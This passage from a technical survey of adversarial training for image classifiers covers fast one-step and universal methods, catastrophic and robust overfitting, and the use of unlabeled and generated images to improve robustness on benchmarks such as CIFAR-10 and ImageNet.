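2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to $\delta$.
3. Move every entry of $\delta$ by the full norm bound in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the bound.
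4. Carry $\delta$ over to the next batch.

This takes twice the computation of ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for the weights and for $\delta$ in the same backward pass and takes almost no longer than ordinary training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a norm bound of 8, along with the number of gradient computations per update.

| Training | Cost | Clean images | Universal attack | Image-specific attack, 20 steps |
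|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, low-cost | about 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |
| Seven-step, image-specific | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |

This training protects against universal perturbations better than seven-step training does, with a quarter of the computation, and keeps more of the clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues doubted whether a perturbation updated only one step at a time could keep up with the changing weights. It evidently did on CIFAR-10, because Shafahi and colleagues computed the universal attacks in the table against the finished networks. But the network remains weak against image-specific attacks.

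The lower-compute version loses more accuracy under attack on ImageNet. With a norm bound of 10, a universal attack left an ordinary AlexNet with 3.9% accuracy, compared with 42.0% after universal training and 28.3% after the lower-compute version. Accuracy on clean images fell from 56.4% to 49.5% with universal training and to 48.4% with the lower-compute version.

### One perturbation per group

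Mummadi and colleagues' shared adversarial training is a compromise between using one perturbation for all images and using a different one for each. They split a batch of 128 images into groups, for example two groups of 64, and run a multi-step attack to look for one perturbation per group that gives the highest average loss when applied to every image in it.

An image's loss has no upper limit, so an attack could raise the average loss by making the network extremely confident in a wrong label for a few images while leaving the rest correctly classified. To prevent this, Mummadi and colleagues stop counting increases in an image's loss once the network's confidence in the correct label falls to 20%. Shafahi and colleagues similarly cap the loss when they compute universal perturbations.

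The reason for using groups is that the worst-case average losses $\rho$ are ordered:

$$\rho_{\text{one for all images}} \le \rho_{\text{one per group}} \le \rho_{\text{one per image}}$$

An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each group of images can also choose the same one for all of them, so the extra freedom never lowers the loss the attacker can achieve. If all attacks are universal, training against one perturbation per image therefore prepares the network for a stronger attacker than it will face, and this lowers clean accuracy. Larger groups bring the training attack closer to a universal one.

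With four attack steps, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds, the same as for ordinary adversarial training. Retraining took 3,118 seconds per epoch on a fixed pool of universal perturbations and 3,840 on a growing pool. Groups of 64 images raised the perturbation size needed for a 75% error rate from 14.9 to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 in a network with 90% clean accuracy. At equal clean accuracy, the size needed was about 5 lower with ordinary adversarial training. Groups of eight did about as well as one perturbation per image.

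Shared training also protects less well against image-specific attacks than ordinary adversarial training does. Mummadi and colleagues tested this on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, with attacks that tried to make it output a different scene. Image-specific perturbations had to reach a size of 5.9 to succeed after shared training, compared with 11 after ordinary adversarial training. Shared training did better against universal perturbations, which had to reach 111.7, compared with 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that an image-specific perturbation can erase features of the picture, such as the edges of a windowsill, while a universal one can only add patterns. Training on shared perturbations therefore mostly teaches the network to withstand added patterns.

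### "Free" and one-step training

Two other methods keep a separate perturbation for each image but compute it more cheaply. Shafahi and colleagues developed "free" adversarial training from their low-cost universal method. It uses each batch several times in a row, typically eight:

1. Add to the images the perturbations left over from the previous pass.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the perturbations.
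3. Update the weights, move every entry of the perturbations by the full norm bound, and clip them to the bound.

The developer divides the number of epochs by eight to make up for the repetition. The total computation then equals that of ordinary training with the original number of epochs, though the method tends to need more epochs.

Wong and colleagues returned to the fast gradient sign method, which Mądry and colleagues had found useless for training at large norm bounds. They changed where it starts:

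1. Give every entry of the perturbation a random value within the norm bound.
2. Compute one gradient at that point and move every entry by 1.25 times the bound in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the perturbation to the bound and update the weights.

Each update takes two gradient computations. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with a norm bound of 8. The test attack had 50 steps and ten random restarts, except in the two rows for the original programs, which used other networks and weaker attacks.

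| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step, original program | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |
| Seven-step, faster schedule | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| Free, original program | 86.0% | 46.3% | 674 |
| Free, faster schedule | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| One-step, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One-step, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |

One-step training reaches 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, while the other two methods need about 17 minutes each with the faster schedule. On ImageNet with a norm bound of 2, one-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Their robust accuracies were almost equal, at 43.4% and 43.3%, but free training had higher clean accuracy, at 64.4% compared with 60.9%. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) got similar results for free training on CIFAR-10 with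 a wider network: 85.9% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, free training reached 62.1% clean and 25.4% robust accuracy.

One-step training can produce genuine robustness. For small classifiers of handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to check whether any perturbation within a norm bound of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the label. The solver verified 96.8% of test images for the network trained with one step and 96.7% for the network trained with many steps. Without the random start, however, the one-step CIFAR-10 classifier had no robustness.

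### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained without a random start can seem robust for many epochs before it fails. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports on one such network, trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. For 22 epochs, its accuracy was similar under one-step and multi-step attacks. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under multi-step attacks fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under one-step attacks rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Because the network was trained on one-step attacks, a developer who tested only with the training attack would think the defense had greatly improved.

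A one-step attack relies on a linear approximation of the loss $L$ around the image:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x) \cdot \delta$$

The fast gradient sign method gives the perturbation that maximizes the right-hand side within an l-infinity bound $\varepsilon$. This is the worst possible perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the bound. But if the loss surface curves, the loss may rise for part of the step and fall before the end.

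One-step training lowers the loss only at the point where the step ends. The network can do this by becoming robust throughout the allowed region, or by bending the loss surface so that the attack overshoots the peak and lands somewhere harmless. In the second case, the network then trains on harmless perturbations, which does nothing to flatten the surface. A multi-step attack changes direction as the gradient changes, so it still finds the peak.

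Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ within the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x), \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

Gradient alignment equals 1 for a linear loss and is near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. New networks start with well-aligned gradients (0.85 in this case), which explains why one-step training works at first.

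Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show in *SORA* how specific the resulting defense is. They trained a network with one-step perturbations of size 8 until it collapsed, then tested it with one-step perturbations of other sizes. Accuracy was 91.3% at size 5 but 38.2% at size 3, so the smaller perturbation did far more damage than the larger one. Under a multi-step attack with a bound of 3, accuracy was 0.2%. They call this epsilon overfitting.

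Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they couldn't trace the problem to particular filters.

### Is lack of variety the cause?

Wong and colleagues suspected that the one-step perturbations were too alike. Without a random start, nearly every entry is either $-\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$, so the network never trains on the values in between, which a random start adds.

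Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running a ten-step attack during training and setting every entry of the result to $-8$ or $8$. This training reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the unmodified ten-step attack, whereas it should have failed if the missing values were the problem. Free training provides similar evidence. Its perturbations start at zero and move in steps of exactly $\varepsilon$, so apart from clipping at the ends of the pixel range, each entry is always $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$. It still reaches 46% robust accuracy.

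Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. For $d$ pixel values and a step of size $\alpha$, they show that the average Euclidean length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 10$, this is $7.1\sqrt{d}$, compared with $8\sqrt{d}$ without the random start. They then trained with a step of size 7 and no random start, which gave 45.4% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 45.6% with a random start. A step of size 8 without a random start gave 36.4%, even when they stopped training before the collapse.

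Teymourian and colleagues point out that the length of the perturbations can't fully explain the collapse. N-FGSM, a one-step method from 2022, starts with noise of up to twice the norm bound and doesn't clip the result, so its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as plain one-step ones. Yet it avoids the collapse on CIFAR-10, even with a bound of 16. They attribute this to the variety of step sizes. However, removing the random variation of step sizes from their own method lowered robust accuracy only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the rule that adapts the step size to the curvature lowered it to 17.2%. Variety therefore seems to matter less than whether the perturbations raise the loss.

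### Where the older remedies fail

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy against a multi-step attack suddenly drops. Wong and colleagues check for this after each epoch by running a five-step attack on one batch of training images, and they keep the earlier weights if accuracy has dropped. This let the network trained without a random start keep 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended early. Li and colleagues also monitor this accuracy, but switch to multi-step training when it drops, which restores the network's robustness.

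Other remedies are meant to prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. It makes one-step training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through a gradient. The table shows the remedies' robust accuracies without early stopping on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The number after each dataset's name is the norm bound.

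| Training | CIFAR-10, 8 | CIFAR-10, 16 | SVHN, 8 | SVHN, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no random start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One-step, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Free | 45.9% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 18.5% |
| Two-step | 48.4% | 9.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| One-step with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| Ten-step | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a random start raises the largest workable perturbation bound only from 6 to 9, and at 10 robust accuracy is zero. Free and two-step training work at larger bounds, but their robust accuracy eventually collapses too. Free training scores 18.5% on SVHN only because the network gives every image the same label, so the score doesn't reflect robustness. On ImageNet with a bound of 6, robust accuracy was 0.1% with the random start and 20.6% without it, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran this test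 only once.

GradAlign prevented the collapse in all four settings, and on CIFAR-10 it did so even with a bound of 32. It also prevented the collapse over 200 epochs, although robust accuracy on test images declined slightly with longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that this decline, known as robust overfitting, is a separate problem from the collapse.

Teymourian and colleagues found that GradAlign also fails on PathMNIST, a dataset of small microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes. With a norm bound of 8, the best of five GradAlign penalty strengths gave 8.7% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack. ZeroGrad, which ignores the smallest entries of the gradient, reached at most 16.4%. N-FGSM scored 18.8% with its standard settings. Halving its step size raised this to 37.1%, but lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. ELLE, which penalizes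 curvature directly, reached 40.5%, but it takes twice as long as SORA and uses three times as much memory.

Even a ten-step test can be too lenient. The N-FGSM network that scored 18.8% on PathMNIST had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### SORA

Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, shortens the step when the loss surface curves. It begins with a random start and computes the gradient $g$ there. Let $p$ be the signs of its entries, which give the direction of the step. The slope of the loss in this direction is $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $g$. After a step of size $\alpha$, the gradient is $g'$ and the slope is $p \cdot g'$. If the slope falls at a steady rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

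$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

For example, if the slope has fallen by half, the peak is twice as far away as the step already taken. If it hasn't fallen at all, the formula gives no peak, and SORA uses its largest allowed step, twice the norm bound.

The program needs no extra passes, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also supply $g'$. This gradient comes too late for the current batch, so SORA uses it for the next one and averages $r$ over recent batches. SORA also replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant of about 5. With a norm bound of 8, the step therefore gets shorter only when the average $r$ falls below about 0.68. Each entry then moves by its own random distance between zero and $\alpha^*$.

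The cosine similarity of the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, gives an early warning. It began to fall about 50 batches, or roughly an eighth of an epoch, before the one-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but takes extra computation. PertAlign works with any one-step method, so a developer could use it to decide when to make the switch to multi-step training that Li and colleagues use, without running a multi-step test each time.

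On PathMNIST, SORA reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% under AutoAttack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 57.3% and 18.6%, compared with 48.3% and 17.2% for AAER, a method that penalizes attacked images whose loss is lower than before the attack. SORA's advantage there is mostly in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SORA and N-FGSM are equally robust with a perturbation bound of 8. With a bound of 16, SORA has lower robust accuracy than N-FGSM (27.1% versus 29.2%) but 6.5 points higher clean accuracy.

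The PathMNIST comparison favors SORA because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its settings on that dataset, while the main results for the other methods use settings from earlier papers. They also searched for better settings for several competitors, but none matched SORA's robust accuracy at its recommended settings. SORA is also sensitive to its settings on PathMNIST, where raising the constant in the numerator from about 5 to about 13 lowered its robust accuracy from 45.6% to 19.9%. The same change made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where SORA nearly always takes the largest step.

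### Borrowing perturbations from other models

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, observed that training on one-step attacks can teach a model to weaken the attacks computed on it instead of resisting strong ones. They therefore added perturbations computed on other, already trained models. The model in training can't weaken these perturbations, so it has to learn to withstand them. Using several networks makes the perturbations more varied, and the method helps most against attackers who can't see the defended model and have to attack a substitute.

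The other models don't change, however, so the attacks computed on them again form a limited set. Researchers later found attacks that transfer better between models and lower the accuracy of these defenses, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged in a revision of their paper. In an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, multi-step perturbations computed on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network left four other networks with 74.9% accuracy on average, while perturbations computed on their universally trained network left the others with 35.4%. A defense trained on perturbations from weak source models may therefore fail when an attacker finds a stronger source.

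The same paper by Tramèr and colleagues introduced an earlier one-step attack with a random start, but it is unreliable for training. When Wong and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

### Choosing a method

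For images as small as CIFAR-10's, multi-step training takes about an hour on one consumer GPU and is the safest choice. Faster methods matter more for large datasets and networks. If the attacker can use only universal perturbations, universal or shared training gives better protection for the same loss of clean accuracy. For image-specific attacks, SORA and N-FGSM are reasonable choices if the developer runs a multi-step test after every epoch. Tuning can use up the computation these methods save, since four one-step runs take as many gradient computations as one seven-step run of the same length.

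In the table, cost again means gradient computations per update, with ordinary training at 1.

| Method | Cost | Diversity gained | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, seven steps | 8 | A new perturbation for every image at every update | Slow on large datasets; lower clean accuracy |
| Universal | 2, or about 1 for the low-cost version | One perturbation that changes with the model | Weak against image-specific attacks |
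| Shared, four steps | 5 | One new perturbation per group at every update | Weaker than multi-step training against image-specific attacks |
| Free | about 1, but with repeated batches | One perturbation per image, carried over between passes | Collapses at large norm bounds; needs more epochs |
| One-step, random start | 2 | A new but cruder perturbation for every image | Catastrophic overfitting, on SVHN even at a bound of 8 |
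| One-step with GradAlign | about 6 | The same as one-step | Fails on PathMNIST |
| N-FGSM | 2 | One-step perturbations with more noise | Needs different settings for different datasets |
| SORA | 2 | One-step perturbations with varied, adaptive step sizes | Sensitive to its settings on PathMNIST; below N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 16 |
| Ensemble | about 2, plus training the other models | Perturbations from several fixed models | Attacks that transfer better than those in training |

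## When the clean training examples are scarce

Adversarial training computes new perturbations at every update, but they don't make up for a shortage of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it uses the same 50,000 images in every epoch. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so the dataset was large enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness.

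### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues studied this difference in a simple model with two classes. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d$ values:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

The vector $\theta^*$ is the center of the positive class, and $g$ is independent Gaussian noise in every value. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise level $\sigma$ is $c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. In high dimensions, the noise in any single value is much larger than the signal, but a classifier can combine evidence from all the values.

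One labeled example $(x_1, y_1)$ is enough to classify new clean examples accurately. The learner sets $w = y_1 x_1$ and labels each new $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. For a new positive example, this product averages $d$, and most of its random variation is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d} = c^2 d$ in size. If $c$ is small enough, the sign is wrong at most 1% of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by $\varepsilon$ lowers the product by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$. These entries are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the sum is about $0.8\,\sigma d$. It grows faster than $d$, and in high dimensions the attacker wins. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in $w$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so the classifier withstands the attack if

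$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{0.8\,\sigma d}{\sqrt{n}} < d, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = 0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

This rough calculation matches a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues, who prove that a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough for 1% error under attack. They also prove that no method can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learner's expected error under attack is about one half, the same as guessing.

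The proof needs only one perturbation per class. From $n$ examples, a learner can form a best estimate $\bar z$ of the class center. If $n$ is small, every entry of $\bar z$ is probably smaller than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can then subtract $\bar z$ from positive examples and add it to negative ones, so the learner can't tell the classes apart. The same two perturbations work against every learner trained on those examples.

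By this rule, training on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, would take seven times as many examples at the same $\varepsilon$. But the rule assumes that the classes are Gaussian clouds with equal, independent noise in every value, that the noise is just low enough for one example to suffice, and that $\varepsilon$ is at most a quarter of the typical entry of $\theta^*$. The lower bound is also an average over randomly drawn class centers. Photographs are very different, so a developer can't use the formula to decide how many to collect.

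The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every value is $-1$ or $+1$. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to $-1$ or $+1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and needs only one example. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of training images a robust digit classifier needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

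### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy throughout training. On CIFAR-10 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the model kept improving on attacked training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same jump and decline in a smaller network.

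Rice and colleagues found this robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust accuracy on test images under l-infinity bounds.

| Dataset and norm bound | Best checkpoint | End of training | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

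The ImageNet result comes from continuing to train a published model, and the model's accuracy varied by about nine points over the last epochs. Still, 1.28 million training images did not prevent the decline.

As with catastrophic overfitting, the simplest remedy is early stopping, which here means keeping the weights from the best point in training. Rice and colleagues compared it with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the model's predictions for clean and attacked versions of an image. The published robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, but it fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained the model to the end. Mądry and colleagues' original method, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the gains reported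 for newer algorithms.

Other remedies helped less. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered peak robust accuracy without preventing the later decline. Wider networks were more robust, but their accuracy under attack still fell between the best and final checkpoints. In a smaller network, early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy, while training to the end with penalties on large weights, random patch erasing or blended pairs of images gave between 44.8% and 51.2%.

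### Choosing the stopping point

If a developer picks the checkpoint that does best on the test set, the reported score will be slightly too high. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images. A developer can do the same:

1. Set aside the images before training begins, with equal numbers from each class.
2. After every epoch, run a multi-step attack on them against the current model.
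3. Save the weights whenever robust accuracy on these images reaches a new high.
4. After training, restore the saved weights and run the test set once.

The checkpoint Rice and colleagues chose this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there. Checking a checkpoint with a 20-step attack on 1,000 images takes 20,000 gradient computations, less than 4% of the number needed for an epoch of ten-step training on the other 49,000 images.

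With 1,000 images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect an eight-point fall but too large to rank neighboring checkpoints reliably. With 100 images, the standard error is five points, so a developer with a small dataset may do better with cross-validation. The developer splits the images into five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the five accuracy curves to find the best epoch. The developer then trains a final model on all the images for that many epochs.

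### Unlabeled images

Early stopping limits the damage from a small dataset but adds nothing to it. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that additional images help even without labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabeled images.
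3. Train a new classifier on both sets with TRADES.

The first classifier doesn't need to be robust, because it labels only clean images. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, this method achieves robustness with only as many labels as ordinary accuracy requires, and all the additional examples can be unlabeled. Their guarantee uses 72 times as many unlabeled examples as the corresponding guarantee for labeled data uses labeled ones, but constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary.

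"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. A classifier selected pictures that fit the ten classes, and any that were close to a test image were excluded. Robust accuracy rose from 55.4%, for TRADES on the labeled images alone, to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Under the stricter AutoAttack, the model's robust accuracy is 59.53%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

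The labels mattered much less than the images. A model trained with only 8,000 labels and the same 500,000 unlabeled images beat the model trained on all 50,000 labeled images. On SVHN, with a norm bound of 4, adding 531,000 unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

Adding more images brought diminishing returns, since 100,000 gave about half the gain of 500,000. In the Gaussian model, irrelevant examples increase the number needed. If only half the unlabeled examples belong to either class, the guarantee requires twice as many relevant examples, or four times as many in total. On CIFAR-10, the method still gave a noticeable gain when half the added images were random. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners have since withdrawn over offensive content.

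### Augmentation with weight averaging

Data augmentation creates altered copies of training images. Rice and colleagues and Carmon and colleagues both found that the stronger kinds added little or nothing to robust accuracy. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got them to work by also averaging the model's weights over the course of training:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

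After each update, the averaged weights $\theta'$ move slightly toward the current weights $\theta$. Training continues from $\theta$, and the developer uses $\theta'$ as the finished model. With $\tau = 0.999$ and batches of 512 images, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs of CIFAR-10.

Averaging works like combining the predictions of several models, which helps most when the models are equally good but make different mistakes. Under robust overfitting, the later models get worse and lower the quality of the average. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, prevents this decline. Its best checkpoint without averaging is no better than with ordinary cropping, but when both use averaging, CutMix's robust accuracy keeps rising throughout training and ends up 3.06 points higher. In a larger network, CutMix with averaging reached 60.07%,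 compared with the previous record of 57.14% without additional data.

### Generated images

The same group then trained a generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, labeled its output with an ordinary classifier, and ran adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*). Adding one million images from a diffusion model raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 60.7%. A larger network trained on 100 million such images reached 66.1%, more than Carmon and colleagues' model had reached with additional real images.

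Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to any procedure that starts from $n$ examples, including one that trains a generator on them, so generated data cannot beat the bound in their Gaussian model. On CIFAR-10, the generator learned only from the original 50,000 images, so the success of generated data there suggests that ordinary adversarial training had left much of the information in those images unused.

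To see why generated images help more than altered copies, Gowal and colleagues found each new image's nearest neighbor among the training images, the test images and the other new images. With an ideal generator, the nearest neighbors would be split evenly among the three sets. For the diffusion model, 29% were training images, 29% were test images and 42% were other generated images. When the researchers blended pairs of training images, 90% of the results were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image. Images from BigGAN, an older generator, were mostly closest to each other, and adding a million of them raised robust accuracy to only 56.0%.

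Gowal and colleagues give three conditions under which generated data is sure to work for a large enough network:

- The labeling classifier is accurate on realistic images.
- The generator doesn't produce images that happen to fool that classifier.
- The generator can produce every kind of realistic image.

In practice, the method still helps when its assumptions are violated. Training with labels from a classifier that was only 74.5% accurate still gave 58.2% robust accuracy. Even blurry random images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, raised robust accuracy by almost a percentage point.

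Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and measured how many generated images it takes to stop robust overfitting. The table reports accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with the same network design and number of training updates in every row.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
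| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The decline disappears at about 500,000 generated images, or ten for each real one. Early stopping then makes almost no difference, and training for longer helps. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. CutMix and other strong augmentations no longer improved robustness once the model trained on a million generated images.

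Image quality also matters. When Wang and colleagues used only five diffusion steps to generate each image, the images were poor and robust accuracy was 57.8%. Accuracy rose to 62.8% with ten steps and 63.4% with 20. Their largest network, trained on 50 million images, reached 70.69%.

A developer who uses generated images should keep the validation images out of the generator's training set. Otherwise the generator may reproduce them, and the score used to choose the stopping point will be too high.

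### The limits of adding images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 robust accuracy record to 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, by training a larger network on 500 million samples. Later methods may have passed this, but RobustBench is of little help in checking. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 models it lists for this test all date from 2018 to 2024.

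To predict how far this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities. For perfect image quality, the loss follows

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. More parameters and images shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. With poorer images, $E$ is larger. The fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics cards that leading laboratories used at the time.

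The formula also helps when less computation is available. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.59%, almost one percentage point higher.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other attacked images correctly, the three members' average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or look like something else. Without these images, the model's score rises to 79.49%. Three researchers are a small panel, but the closeness of their accuracy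 to the predicted ceiling suggests that a bound of 8 is too large for some of these small images.

Generated images have helped less on ImageNet. With a norm bound of 4, five million of them raised Gowal and colleagues' robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3%. That is about four generated images per real one. The same ratio added 5.5 points in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, but that experiment used a better generator and a different network. Larger models also generally have higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

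### When the generator lacks data too

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, far more than many medical collections have. TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures, has 500 for each of its 200 classes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on TinyImageNet, a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. A generator trained on all of ImageNet, which includes the same classes, raised it to 31.3%. Most of the larger gain therefore came from the additional pictures used to train the second generator.

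A developer with a few hundred medical scans should expect even less from a generator trained on those scans alone. The generator may memorize them, and the classifier that labels its output may be inaccurate. To check for memorization, the developer can use Gowal and colleagues' nearest-neighbor comparison, which finds the closest real scan to each generated one among the training scans and an equal number of held-out scans. If the closest scan is much more often a training scan, the generator is mostly copying.

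Unlabeled scans from the same kind of machine are probably a better source, because robust self-training needs few labels. Another option is a generator trained on a larger collection of similar scans. Early stopping and weight averaging need no extra images, so it makes sense to start with them. CutMix needs none either, but it is riskier here because the pasted patch can cover the small lesion that determines the label.

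### More images do not add attacks

All these methods add images to the outer minimization of adversarial training, but the inner maximization still searches the same set of perturbations. Additional images don't help against attacks if the training includes no attacks. When Carmon and colleagues used their 500,000 images in ordinary training, the classifier reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Robustness within a norm bound also doesn't protect against changes outside it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites earlier work in which leading models failed on images that were only shifted or rotated, which can change many pixels by far more than 8.

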